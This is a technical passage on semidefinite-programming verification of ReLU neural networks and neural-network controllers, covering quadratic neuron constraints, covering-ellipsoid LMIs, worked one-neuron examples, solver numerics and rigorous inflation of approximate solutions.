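The S-procedure finds a proof whenever the claim is true, provided there is only one known inequality and it holds strictly at some point. A neural network needs several inequalities for every neuron, and with more than one, a true claim may have no such proof.

### Quadratic constraints for neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer, and write v = W₀x + b₀ for the inputs to its neurons and z = max(0, v) for their outputs. Each neuron satisfies

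zᵢ ≥ 0, zᵢ ≥ vᵢ, zᵢ² = vᵢzᵢ

The equation is the same as zᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) = 0, so zᵢ is either 0 or vᵢ. The inequalities require it to be the larger of the two, so the three conditions together describe the ReLU exactly.

Fazlyab and colleagues add a constraint that links pairs of neurons. The line through any two points on the graph of the ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so for neurons i and j

(zⱼ − zᵢ)² ≤ (zⱼ − zᵢ)(vⱼ − vᵢ)

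Inputs of −1 and 2, for instance, produce outputs of 0 and 2, and the inequality becomes 4 ≤ 6. If we substitute zᵢ² = vᵢzᵢ and zⱼ² = vⱼzⱼ, the right side minus the left side is

zⱼ(zᵢ − vᵢ) + zᵢ(zⱼ − vⱼ)

All four factors are non-negative, so both products are too. The slope constraint requires only the sum of the products to be non-negative, which is weaker than requiring each product to be non-negative.

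The S-procedure needs a weighted sum of all these constraints:

Σᵢ [λᵢ(vᵢzᵢ − zᵢ²) + νᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) + ηᵢzᵢ] + Σᵢ<ⱼ λᵢⱼ[(zⱼ − zᵢ)(vⱼ − vᵢ) − (zⱼ − zᵢ)²] ≥ 0

The multipliers νᵢ, ηᵢ and λᵢⱼ must be non-negative, while λᵢ can have either sign. In matrix form, twice this sum is (v; z; 1)ᵀQ(v; z; 1) with

Q = (0 T −ν; T −2T ν + η; −νᵀ (ν + η)ᵀ 0)

Here T is the sum of the diagonal matrix with entries λᵢ and a term λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ for each pair i, j, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

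Smooth activation functions such as tanh satisfy no such equation, so their description is looser. If |v| ≤ v̄, the value z = tanh v lies between αv and v, with α = tanh(v̄)/v̄, so (z − αv)(v − z) ≥ 0. The slope α is about 0.76 at v̄ = 1 and approaches 1 as v̄ shrinks, which narrows the allowed region between the lines z = αv and z = v.

### Describing the set of starting states

An ellipsoid of starting states with centre c and shape matrix P needs one multiplier τ ≥ 0:

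τ(1 − (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c)) ≥ 0

A box with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ needs one multiplier for each coordinate, applied to the inequality (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0. For a polytope, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the face inequalities together in pairs. A single product can admit points outside the polytope, because a point that violates both inequalities in a pair also makes their product positive. For example, a point beyond the upper right corner of a box satisfies the product inequality for the top and right faces, but violates the one for the left and right faces. If the polytope is bounded, the full set of pairs excludes every outside point.

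The points in a box satisfy many product inequalities beyond the n needed to define it, such as (x₁ − l₁)(u₂ − x₂) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues report that adding these did not tighten their bounds. But adding products that involve the neurons can, as the one-neuron example below shows.

### The containment condition and its proof

The next state, or the network's output, is an affine function of x and z:

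y = Cx + Dz + d

For a network on its own, C = 0, D = W₁ and d = b₁. The matrices M_in, M_mid and M_out represent three quadratic functions of the same vector (x; z; 1):

- M_in represents τ(1 − (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c)), or the corresponding sum for a box or polytope.
- M_mid represents the weighted sum of neuron constraints, with W₀x + b₀ in place of v.
- M_out represents ‖A(Cx + Dz + d) + b‖² − 1.

For an ellipsoidal starting set and the matrix Q above, the first two are

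M_in = τ(−P⁻¹ 0 P⁻¹c; 0 0 0; cᵀP⁻¹ 0 1 − cᵀP⁻¹c)

M_mid = EᵀQE, with E = (W₀ 0 b₀; 0 I 0; 0 0 1)

The covering-ellipsoid theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues is that the ellipsoid contains f(X) if some choice of multipliers gives

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0

To prove this, let x be any point in X and let z be the network's hidden outputs for x. Multiplying the matrix inequality by (x; z; 1)ᵀ on the left and (x; z; 1) on the right gives three terms whose sum is at most zero. The M_in term is non-negative because x is in X, and the M_mid term is non-negative because z satisfies the neuron constraints. The M_out term is therefore at most zero, which means ‖Af(x) + b‖ ≤ 1.

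The proof uses only pairs (x, z) that the network can produce, but the matrix inequality has to hold at every pair. The relaxation gap arises because the multipliers may be unable to cancel the effect of all the impossible pairs.

### Removing the products of unknowns

The condition is not yet an LMI. Expanding the square in M_out produces blocks such as DᵀA²D and terms such as bᵀb, which multiply unknowns together. The Schur complement, a standard identity for block matrices, removes the products. Define

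L = (CᵀA; DᵀA; dᵀA + bᵀ)

which is affine in A and b, and let e be the vector with a 1 in its last position and zeros elsewhere. Then M_out = LLᵀ − eeᵀ, and the containment condition is equivalent to

(M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ L; Lᵀ −I) ⪯ 0

To see why, multiply this larger matrix on both sides by a vector (ξ; w), which gives

ξᵀ(M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ)ξ + 2ξᵀLw − wᵀw

For a fixed ξ, the choice w = Lᵀξ maximizes the larger matrix's quadratic form, and the maximum is ξᵀ(M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ + LLᵀ)ξ. So the larger matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when the original one is.

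Every entry is now affine in A, b and the multipliers. Minimising −log det A subject to this LMI gives the smallest ellipsoid that the constraints can certify.

Hu and colleagues describe the original condition as not convex in A and b, but "nonlinear" would be more accurate. The original condition has the same unknowns and solutions as the LMI, so its solution set is also convex. The Schur complement only puts the condition into a form that solvers accept.

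Fazlyab and colleagues tried the program on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. With 50 neurons, the LMI has 55 rows: two for the inputs, 50 for the neurons, one for the constant and two for the output. The inputs were Gaussian with mean (1; 1) and variances 1 and 2, and the starting set was the ellipsoid that contains 95 per cent of them, with half-axes of about 2.45 and 3.46. Any ellipsoid that contains the image of that set also contains the network's output with probability at least 95 per cent. They plot the computed ellipsoids over 10,000 sampled outputs and over the image itself, but do not report the excess area.

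### One neuron worked in full

A single neuron is small enough to solve by hand. Let y = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, so that the true image is the interval from 0 to 1. The enclosing ellipsoid is an interval |ay + b| ≤ 1 with a > 0, and its length is 2/a. The containment condition requires

τ(1 − x²) + λ(xy − y²) + ν(y − x) + ηy + (ay + b)² − 1 ≤ 0

for every pair of real numbers x and y. At the pair (1, 1) most terms vanish, and the same happens at (−1, −1), leaving

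η + (a + b)² − 1 ≤ 0

−η + (b − a)² − 1 ≤ 0

Adding these and halving gives

a² + b² ≤ 1

So a is at most 1, and the LMI cannot certify any interval shorter than 2. It does certify the choice a = 1, b = 0, because with τ = 1, λ = 2 and ν = η = 0, the left side of the condition is −(x − y)², which is never positive. The smallest interval that the LMI certifies is therefore [−1, 1], twice as long as the true image.

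The neuron cannot produce the pair (−1, −1), because its output at −1 is 0. This pair violates only the constraint y ≥ 0. Raising the multiplier η lowers the left side at (−1, −1) but raises the left side by the same amount at (1, 1), a real input-output pair that has to stay inside the interval.

The same constraints do much better when the task is to find one-sided bounds, or half-spaces. To prove that y ≤ h, replace the output term by y − h. Setting λ = 2τ and ν = η = 0 turns the left side into

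y − h + τ − τy² − τ(x − y)²

The expression y − τy² is largest at y = 1/(2τ), where it equals 1/(4τ), so the proof works when h ≥ τ + 1/(4τ). This bound is smallest at τ = ½, which gives h = 1. With these values, the left side is −½(x − y)² − ½(y − 1)². The constraints already include y ≥ 0, so two half-spaces give exactly [0, 1].

The difference arises because each half-space has its own multipliers, whereas an ellipsoid must bound the set in every direction with the same multipliers. In the interval case, for any a and b with a² + b² = 1 and b ≤ 0, the multipliers τ = a², λ = 2a², η = −2ab and ν = 0 satisfy the LMI and so prove containment. Choosing a = 0.8 and b = −0.6 gives the interval [−0.5, 2]. In this family the lower end is always −1 divided by the upper end, so the lower end can approach the true value of 0 only if the upper end goes to infinity. Intersecting several intervals removes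 some of this looseness. For example, [−0.5, 2] and [−1, 1] together give [−0.5, 1].

One more constraint makes the ellipsoidal bound exact. Since y lies between 0 and 1, the product y(1 − y) is non-negative. Give it the multiplier 4, set the others to zero, and take a = 2 and b = −1:

4y(1 − y) + (2y − 1)² − 1 = 0

The inequality |2y − 1| ≤ 1 holds exactly when y is in [0, 1]. The bound y ≤ 1 can come from interval arithmetic, from the half-space program just solved, or directly from the input set. In the last case, multiplying 1 − x ≥ 0 by y ≥ 0 gives y − xy ≥ 0, which becomes y − y² ≥ 0 because xy = y².

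The water tank behaves similarly. Its level starts between 0 and 2 metres, so the neuron max(0, x) is always on and only the overflow neuron z = max(0, x − 1) needs the ReLU constraints. Without product constraints, the smallest interval that passes is [0, 1.6], while the true image is [0, 1.1]. No shorter interval passes because the constraints allow the pairs x = 2, z = 0 and x = 0, z = 0, which give next levels of 1.6 and 0. The first pair is the same impossible combination that loosened the interval-arithmetic bound. Half-space bounds from the same constraints again give the exact interval.

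### Using bounds on individual neurons

The ReLU constraints so far are global, meaning they hold for every real input. Over a limited set of starting states, some neurons are always on or always off. Interval arithmetic can find many of these with little computation, and Fazlyab and colleagues ran it before every SDP in their experiments. If a neuron is always on, zᵢ = vᵢ and νᵢ may have either sign; if it is always off, zᵢ = 0 and ηᵢ may have either sign. If two neurons are both always on or both always off, their slope constraint becomes an equation, so λᵢⱼ may also have either sign.

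This can remove an error that global constraints leave even in very simple cases. Let y = max(0, x) with x between −3 and −1. The neuron is always off, so the output is always 0, yet the best bound the global constraints give is y ≤ 1/8. An S-procedure proof combines constraints linearly, so it cannot rule out a weighted mixture of pairs (x, y) that satisfies every constraint on average. One such mixture gives (2, 2) weight 1/16 and (−2, 0) weight 15/16. The input constraint is 1 − (x + 2)² ≥ 0, and the mixture satisfies it on average because the weighted average of (x + 2)² is exactly 1, even though x = 2 is far outside the input range. The mixture also satisfies every neuron constraint on average, and its average output is 1/8. Once interval arithmetic has shown that the neuron is off, η = −1 is allowed, and y + ηy = 0 proves that y ≤ 0.

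Adding products of known inequalities is the main way to tighten the relaxation for neurons that can switch. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that SDP relaxations can be loose even with one hidden layer, and recommends cuts from the reformulation-linearisation technique, which multiplies pairs of linear constraints. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio add these cuts a few at a time to a program split by layers, because adding them all at once takes a lot of computation.

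In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) use a much larger collection of products. They split each neuron into the non-negative numbers z and z − v, include the slack in each input constraint, and require the product of any two of these quantities to be non-negative. The collection includes, as separate products, the two that are summed in the slope constraint, and also the product y(1 − x) that repaired the one-neuron example. Across 100 ReLU networks, their bounds matched the exact value in 95 per cent of cases, while the standard SDP left large gaps. They also cite an earlier experiment in which leaving out the non-negativity requirement led to relative errors between 10² and 10⁴.

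Zhang and colleagues bound one linear function of the output at a time, so their 95 per cent figure does not apply to ellipsoids. The products can still be used, because each is a quadratic inequality that an analyst can add to M_mid with its own multiplier. A network with many neurons has too many pairs to include them all. The most natural products to start with come from the bounds on each undecided neuron, zᵢ(z̄ᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0, where z̄ᵢ is the neuron's largest possible output.

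### Adding a plant

In a closed loop, the ellipsoid has to contain the next state of the whole system. Suppose the physical system, which control engineers call the plant, is linear and known, and the network has one hidden layer:

y = Fx + G(W₁z + b₁)

This already has the form Cx + Dz + d, with C = F, D = GW₁ and d = Gb₁. The input and neuron terms do not change. For the double integrator with the one-neuron controller u = −max(0, 0.5p + v), the next state is

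y = Fx − (0.5; 1)z

Keeping x and z in the same expression preserves the link between a state and the control input it causes. For example, in the scalar system y = x − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −1 and 0, and half-space bounds from the ReLU constraints give exactly that interval. Bounding the control input separately shows only that it lies between −1 and 0. Adding that range to a state between −1 and 1 gives [−2, 1], which is three times as long as the true interval.

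Real actuators have limits, and Hu and colleagues include them by writing the clipping operation as two more ReLU layers. If the controller asks for an input u and the limits are u̲ and ū, then

w = max(0, u − u̲) + u̲

u_clipped = ū − max(0, ū − w)

With limits of −1 and 1, a requested input of 3 gives w = 3 and a clipped input of 1, and a requested input of −5 gives w = −1 and a clipped input of −1. The clipping neurons satisfy the same quadratic constraints as the other neurons.

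A nonlinear plant needs another step. *Reachability Set Analysis of Closed-Loop Nonlinear Systems with Neural Network Controllers* embeds the plant in a linear parameter-varying model, a linear model whose matrices depend on a bounded parameter. For a pendulum, for example, we can write sin θ = ρθ, where ρ lies between about 0.959 and 1 for angles up to 0.5 radians. If the next state is affine in ρ, we can write the LMI at both extreme values of ρ, with the same A and b. Any value in between gives a next state on the line segment between the two extreme ones, and an ellipsoid that contains both endpoints also contains the segment because it is convex. The embedding can make the bound looser, because the bound also covers trajectories in which ρ is unrelated to θ.

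### The whole network or one layer at a time

For a network with several hidden layers, one LMI can cover all of them. The vector (x; z; 1) becomes (x; z₁; …; zₘ; 1), and each layer adds constraints that link its outputs to those of the previous layer. Fazlyab and colleagues call the resulting program DeepSDP. Hu and colleagues analyse a quadrotor controller with six states, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and three clipped inputs. The vector then has 77 entries, and the Schur complement adds six rows to the matrix.

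A single LMI can also use slope constraints between neurons in different layers. In the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, dropping the slope constraints between neurons in the same layer cost nothing, while including them for all pairs in a deep network tightened the bounds considerably. Even so, the relaxation gap grows with depth. They computed upper bounds on a single output for random networks with ten inputs, averaging over 100 networks at each depth:

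| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 3004.9 |

DeepSDP overestimates the maximum by about 5 per cent with one hidden layer and 24 per cent with two. These figures are for half-space bounds, so an ellipsoid's overestimate could be larger.

The alternative is to enclose the output of each layer in an ellipsoid and use that ellipsoid as the input set for the next layer. Each program is smaller, but the ellipsoids may be degenerate. The inputs to a layer of neurons form an affine image of the previous ellipsoid, with shape matrix WPWᵀ. When a layer is wider than the one before it, this matrix has no inverse. With two inputs and ten neurons, for instance, the image is a two-dimensional ellipse in a ten-dimensional space. Fazlyab and colleagues guarantee ellipsoids of full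 dimension only if no layer is wider than the one before it and every weight matrix has full rank.

Many controllers break this rule at the first layer. The double-integrator controller of Hu and colleagues goes from two states to ten neurons and then to five, and the quadrotor's goes from six states to 32. Working layer by layer also discards the relation between the state and the control input, which the plant term needs. For a closed loop with a network this small, the single LMI is better. For much larger networks, solving the LMI takes too much computation, and *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, 2025) instead builds constraints between neurons into a faster bound-propagation method.

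### When the relaxation is exact

A relaxation is tight when its bound equals the true value. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) prove that DeepSDP is tight under certain conditions on the network and the input set, for safety limits given by half-spaces or polytopes:

| Network | Input set | Condition for a tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, max(0, x + b₀) | Interval | The midpoint of the interval is at least −b₀ |
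| One hidden layer | Ball | None stated |
| One hidden layer, W₀ = I | Box | Reduces to the one-neuron case |

For one neuron, the condition is that the midpoint of the pre-activation v = x + b₀ is not negative. This is sufficient but not necessary for an exact upper bound on the output. If v has midpoint m < 0 and half-width r, a direct calculation with the constraints above shows that the bound is still exact when r ≥ 2|m|. When r is smaller, the bound is r²/(4|m|), which is too high. For example, the interval from −4 to 2 has midpoint −1 and half-width 3, so the bound is the correct value, 2.

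The result for balls seems to need a similar condition. A ball in one dimension is an interval, and the interval from −2.5 to 0.5 with zero bias has m = −1 and r = 1.5. The true maximum output is 0.5, but the relaxation proves only a bound of 0.5625. No choice of multipliers can improve on this, because the input-output pairs (1, 1) and (−1, 0), with weights 9/16 and 7/16, satisfy all the constraints on average and have an average output of 0.5625, even though an input of 1 is outside the interval. Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 0.5 here, so adding known neuron bounds removes the error.

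None of these results guarantees a tight ellipsoid. The neuron y = max(0, x) on [−1, 1] has a midpoint of 0 and no bias, so it meets the condition for one neuron. Its half-space bounds are exact, but its smallest certified ellipsoid is twice as long as the image. An analyst who needs to check only a few linear limits can bound each one directly from the LMI and avoid this extra loss.

A follow-up, *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026), extends exactness to some networks in which neurons share inputs. The inputs must form a box, and each undecided neuron may share inputs with at most one other. The shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single linear combination, and whatever value that combination takes, each neuron's private inputs must still be able to switch the neuron on or off. The proof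 also needs a condition on the linear function being bounded. It relies on a stronger relaxation than DeepSDP, one that allows polynomial multipliers and terms up to degree four. Neurons in an ordinary fully connected layer nearly all share the same inputs, so few trained controllers would qualify.

Some authors test for tightness by checking whether the matrix in the solver's dual solution has rank one, which corresponds to a single worst-case input. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) shows that this test is too strict by giving an example where the bound is exact but the solution combines several worst-case inputs. Such combinations are normal for ellipsoids. For example, the exact interval [0, 1] for the single neuron touches the image at both ends, and its dual solution is an equal mixture of the outputs 0 and 1.

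## Solving the program and checking the answer

We now minimise −log det A over A, b and the multipliers, subject to the LMI. Conic solvers accept linear objectives and a few types of constraint, so a modelling package must first rewrite the logarithm. The solver's solution satisfies the LMI only approximately, so a further step is needed to obtain an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the reachable set.

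### Rewriting the log-determinant

The usual method adds a lower triangular matrix Z of new unknowns. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the same diagonal entries d₁, …, dₙ as Z, and require

(A Z; Zᵀ D) ⪰ 0

By the Schur complement, A − ZD⁻¹Zᵀ is then positive semidefinite, so det A is at least det(ZD⁻¹Zᵀ). This lower bound equals d₁d₂…dₙ because the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The choice Z = LD always attains the bound, where LDLᵀ is the factorization of A with ones on the diagonal of L. For the scaling matrix (0.75 −0.25; −0.25 0.75), this gives Z = (0.75 0; −0.25 0.667), whose diagonal entries multiply to det A = 0.5.

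It remains to maximise the product d₁…dₙ. Solvers that support exponential cones, which are constraints of the form e^t ≤ d, maximise t₁ + … + tₙ with one such constraint per entry. For other solvers, the package maximises the root s = (d₁…dₙ)^(1/n) using 2×2 LMIs. With two entries, (d₁ s; s d₂) ⪰ 0 means s² ≤ d₁d₂. With six entries, six constraints of this kind are enough:

w₁² ≤ d₁d₂, w₂² ≤ d₃d₄, w₃² ≤ d₅d₆, w₄² ≤ w₁w₂, w₅² ≤ w₃s, s² ≤ w₄w₅

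Together they give s⁶ ≤ d₁…d₆. Both versions lead to the same ellipsoid.

### Inside an interior-point solver

An interior-point method stays strictly inside the constraints by adding a penalty that grows without limit near their edge. Let K be the matrix that the Schur-complement LMI requires to be negative semidefinite. The penalised objective is

−log det A − μ [log det(−K) + Σ log(multiplier)]

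where the sum covers the multipliers that must be non-negative. The solver takes Newton steps, each of which solves a linear system for the changes in all the unknowns, and gradually reduces μ. In the textbook version, the minimiser for a given μ has a log det A within mμ of the optimum, where m is the number of rows of K plus the number of sign constraints.

Most solvers also track a dual solution, which here is a matrix of averages of products, such as xᵢzⱼ, over weighted mixtures of input-output pairs like those in the previous section. Any dual solution gives a lower bound on the size of a certified ellipsoid. The solver stops when the gap between this bound and the size of its own ellipsoid and any constraint violations are all below preset tolerances.

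### The size of a real controller

The quadrotor controller of Hu and colleagues has 6 states, 64 hidden neurons and 6 clipping neurons, so the lifted vector (x; z; 1) has 77 entries and K has 83 rows.

| Unknowns | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairwise multipliers λᵢⱼ | 70·69/2 = 2,415 |
| Single-neuron multipliers λᵢ, νᵢ, ηᵢ | 3·70 = 210 |
| Multiplier τ for the starting ellipsoid | 1 |
| Entries of A and b | 21 + 6 = 27 |
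| Total | 2,653 |

Of these, 2,556 must be non-negative, so m = 2,639. Setting μ = 10⁻¹⁰ then brings log det A within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of its optimum.

The pairwise multipliers account for most of the memory and computing time. A dense Newton matrix with 2,653 rows needs 56 megabytes. Doubling the neurons to 140 raises the number of unknowns to 10,178, which increases the memory to about 830 megabytes and makes the matrix 56 times slower to factor. The number of pairs grows as the square of the number of neurons, the memory as the fourth power and the factoring time as the sixth. Fazlyab and colleagues measured average times of 0.82 seconds with one hidden layer and 165 seconds with five, on a personal computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

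Dropping all the pairwise multipliers leaves 238 unknowns, but this helps only if the solver receives the problem in a suitable form. Some modelling packages treat the LMI as a matrix variable with one equation per distinct entry, so an 83-row matrix produces 3,486 equations with or without the pairwise multipliers.

This probably explains a result that surprised Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022) in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*. Their program for a learned cart-pole model had an LMI of size 484 and ran out of memory on a server with 692 gigabytes. With one equation per entry, the Newton matrix alone would need about 110 gigabytes. Using a package that replaces the problem with its dual often made solving more than ten times faster, so switching to the dual is worth trying before weakening the bound.

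### Cheaper programs and what they lose

We can make the program smaller by removing neurons that are always off and replacing each always-on neuron with the affine function of the previous layer that it computes. In a single LMI, this substitution can only tighten the bound, because the LMI then has to hold at fewer pairs.

Fazlyab and colleagues lost no accuracy when they dropped the pairs within a layer. Doing the same for the quadrotor would remove 998 of its 2,415 pairs. The other 1,417 link different layers and do tighten the bounds.

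Without those cross-layer pairs, the LMI has many zero blocks, since each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. Chordal decomposition uses this pattern to replace the large LMI with an equivalent set of smaller, overlapping ones. Cross-layer pairs improve accuracy the most, but they interfere with the decomposition by filling in some of the zeros, because each pair's constraint multiplies one neuron's output by the other's input. Xue and colleagues leave out the pairwise multipliers and cite a counterexample to their general use, but the ReLU version in the previous section is still valid because it follows from two non-negative products.

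How much computation decomposition saves depends on the network's depth. Each block has to hold two adjacent layers plus the last one, so the quadrotor's 83 rows would split into overlapping blocks of 48, 74 and 45. The cubes of these sizes, a rough measure of computation, add up to slightly more than 83³, so decomposition saves nothing here. But for the cart-pole model, Xue and colleagues chained up to 30 copies of a network with four hidden layers, and their most decomposed version scaled best.

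Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) report recent running times for larger networks in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*. They used the solver MOSEK on a 64-core machine to check whether small changes to an image of a digit could change a classifier's answer. The times are averages per image, and the last two columns count the images each method certified.

| Program | 9 layers of 100 | 9 layers of 200 | Certified, smaller | Certified, larger |
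|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 6,717 s | 48,817 s | not reported | not reported |
| Split by layers | 559 s | 906 s | 41 of 96 | 56 of 100 |
| Split, with 10% of product constraints | 3,699 s | 12,184 s | 41 of 96 | 56 of 100 |
| All classes at once, stable neurons removed | 5,896 s | 5,054 s | 25 of 96 | 71 of 100 |

The product constraints made the split program 7 to 13 times slower without certifying any more images. Boyer and colleagues could include far more of them in the last program because it handles every wrong answer in one optimisation. Its poorer result on the smaller network comes partly from removing always-on neurons. In a split program, removing them by substitution creates products between distant layers, which Boyer and colleagues replace with looser linear bounds.

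First-order solvers avoid the Newton matrix. Each iteration takes one eigenvalue decomposition and some fast linear algebra, but high accuracy can require many iterations. Low-rank solvers write the dual matrix as UUᵀ, where U has only a few columns, which saves memory but makes the problem non-convex. The result limits how small the ellipsoid can be but doesn't prove containment, so the analyst still has to recover valid multipliers. Boyer and colleagues consider GPU versions of these solvers promising.

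Other methods, such as Chiu's bound propagation, need no SDP solver. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses linear programs on a partitioned starting set and reports bounds ten times tighter than those of an earlier closed-loop method, in half the time.

### Why "optimal" is not a proof

A solver reports "optimal" when every error is below its tolerance, so the largest eigenvalue of K may be slightly positive. JuMP's minimal-ellipse example, which uses the first-order solver SCS, tightens the default tolerance because with the default the ellipse would not contain the given shapes. Even with the tighter tolerance, the solver reports a maximum of −4.04358 and a dual upper bound of −4.04364. A maximum cannot exceed a valid upper bound, so at least one of the two solutions must violate its constraints slightly, although the solver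 labels both feasible.

Such an error can invalidate a bound. For the neuron y = max(0, x) on [−1, 1], the LMI certifies a = 1 and b = 0, with τ = 1 and λ = 2. If a loosely converged solver instead returns a² = 1.001, the interval becomes |y| ≤ 0.9995, which excludes the true output y = 1.

Karam, Fiacchini and Tacchi-Bénard (2026), in *Beyond Ellipsoids*, compute probabilistic reachable sets for systems with saturated inputs. They check their solver's output because tolerances can produce numerical artefacts. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, decided against MOSEK partly for this reason. In one case, MOSEK's solution violated equality constraints by about 10⁻⁶, and one of its settings can allow negative eigenvalues in a matrix that should be positive semidefinite.

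### Inflating the ellipsoid

A short calculation turns approximate output into a proof:

1. Set any negative τ, νᵢ, ηᵢ or λᵢⱼ to zero, apart from multipliers that are free because a neuron is always on or always off. The input and neuron terms are now non-negative at every real input-output pair.
2. Recompute M = M_in + M_mid + M_out from the clipped multipliers and the returned A and b, and find a rigorous upper bound ε ≥ 0 on its largest eigenvalue. One way is a Cholesky factorisation of εI − M in interval arithmetic. If every pivot is certainly positive, no eigenvalue of M exceeds ε.
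3. Use interval arithmetic to find a number R² that is at least the squared length of the lifted vector ξ = (x; z; 1) for every permitted start.
4. Divide A and b by √(1 + εR²).

For any x in the starting set, ξᵀMξ ≤ ε‖ξ‖² ≤ εR². Since the input and neuron terms are non-negative,

‖Af(x) + b‖² − 1 ≤ εR²

and the enlarged ellipsoid contains f(x). Its centre stays where it was, and every half-axis grows by the factor √(1 + εR²).

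In the one-neuron example, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.0005 and R² = 3, because x, y and the constant 1 are all at most 1 in size. The interval grows from |y| ≤ 0.9995 to |y| ≤ 1.00025, which contains every output.

For a larger network, take ε = 10⁻⁶ and R² = 10⁴, which allows each of 77 entries a size of about 11. The half-axes grow by a factor of 1.005 and the volume of a six-dimensional ellipsoid by 3 per cent. With ε = 10⁻³, the half-axes would grow by a factor of 3.3. A fast solver with low accuracy can therefore still give a valid bound, but the bound may be too loose to be useful.

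Researchers in other fields have also validated SDP answers. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) computes rigorous error bounds from the approximate output of any conic solver, and reports that they are reasonably easy to obtain even for large and ill-conditioned problems. *Three-point bounds for sphere packing* (2022), which needs exact solutions for a mathematical proof, solves the program with the high-precision solver SDPA-GMP and then uses interval arithmetic to prove that an exact solution exists. Ellipsoids are an easier case because any multipliers with valid signs suffice, and the inflation absorbs the remaining error.

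### Symptoms of trouble and their fixes

Badly scaled states produce matrix entries of very different sizes. The quadrotor's starting ellipsoid has half-axes of 0.05 in position and 0.01 in velocity, and its centre is several metres from the origin, so the entries of M_in that multiply τ range from −400 to about −30,000. Substituting x = c + P^(1/2)s turns the starting set into the unit ball in s, and these entries become −1, 0 and 1. This changes only the input coordinates, so the smallest ellipsoid stays the same. Dividing each entry of the lifted vector by its largest possible magnitude also helps, and reduces R² to at most 77.

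If the returned ellipsoid is nearly flat, or the solver reports an unbounded problem because the reachable set has no thickness, adding the LMI A ⪯ αI keeps every half-axis at least 1/α long. With α = 1,000 and positions in metres, no half-axis can be shorter than a millimetre.

The program is infeasible if no ellipsoid of any size passes the test. Xue and colleagues got an infeasible program when they used only sector constraints to bound the ratio of output size to input size. For an ellipsoidal bound, adding zᵢ(z̄ᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron guarantees a solution if the starting set is a bounded ellipsoid. This works because, with small multipliers on these constraints and on the starting set, and a small enough A, the −1 in M_out outweighs all the other terms. If the solver still reports infeasibility, the likely cause is a coding error or poor numerical conditioning.

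Those same bounds can cause trouble in deep networks. Suppose a neuron's upper bound is zero, so the constraint is −y² ≥ 0. Proving y ≤ h with multiplier δ requires y − h − δy² ≤ 0 for every y, so h ≥ 1/(4δ). Proving the true bound, y ≤ 0, would require an infinite multiplier. Even with δ = 250,000, we can prove only y ≤ 10⁻⁶. In the dual, the neuron's average square must be zero, so no dual solution is strictly positive definite and the dual has no interior for the method to work in.

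Ueda and colleagues found that this interior shrinks with depth. Using 512-bit arithmetic on networks with 20 neurons per layer, they looked for the dual matrix whose smallest eigenvalue was as large as possible. For one set of networks, that eigenvalue fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight, and was zero to within numerical error with ten. They then tried several remedies with an ordinary-precision solver, and counted how often it closed the gap to 10⁻⁶:

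| Layers | Standard program | With diagonal scaling | Without hidden-layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 8% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Removing the hidden-layer bounds helped, though scaling did not, and the certified values changed little. But those values bounded a single linear function of the output. The hidden-layer bounds can matter much more for ellipsoids, and in the one-neuron example they halved the interval. It makes sense to keep them for a controller with two or three hidden layers. In a deeper network, one can first try raising the smallest upper bounds, which keeps them valid, and remove the hidden-layer bounds only if the solver still fails.

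When the feasible set has no interior, a small residual is also a poor guide to accuracy. The matrix (1 u; u 0) is positive semidefinite only if u = 0, but changing the last entry to 10⁻⁸ allows u to be as large as 10⁻⁴. *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) derives general bounds of this kind, in which the distance to an exact solution can grow as the square root, fourth root or an even higher root of the residual. Inflation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on that distance.

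## Carrying the ellipsoid forward in time

A single program covers a single step. To cover several, an analyst can take the ellipsoid it returns, use it as the set of starting states, and solve the program again:

R̄₀ = X₀, R̄ₜ₊₁ = the smallest ellipsoid certified to contain f(R̄ₜ)

Every R̄ₜ contains the true reachable set Rₜ, but each program also has to cover the successors of any unreachable states in the previous ellipsoid.

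### The recursion and the wrapping effect

The input term of each step, τ(1 − ‖Ax + b‖²), uses the scaling matrix A and offset b from the previous step directly, so P doesn't need to be computed. A and b should come from the inflated ellipsoid, not the solver's raw output, because if a raw ellipsoid misses a reachable state, later ellipsoids may miss every state that follows from it.

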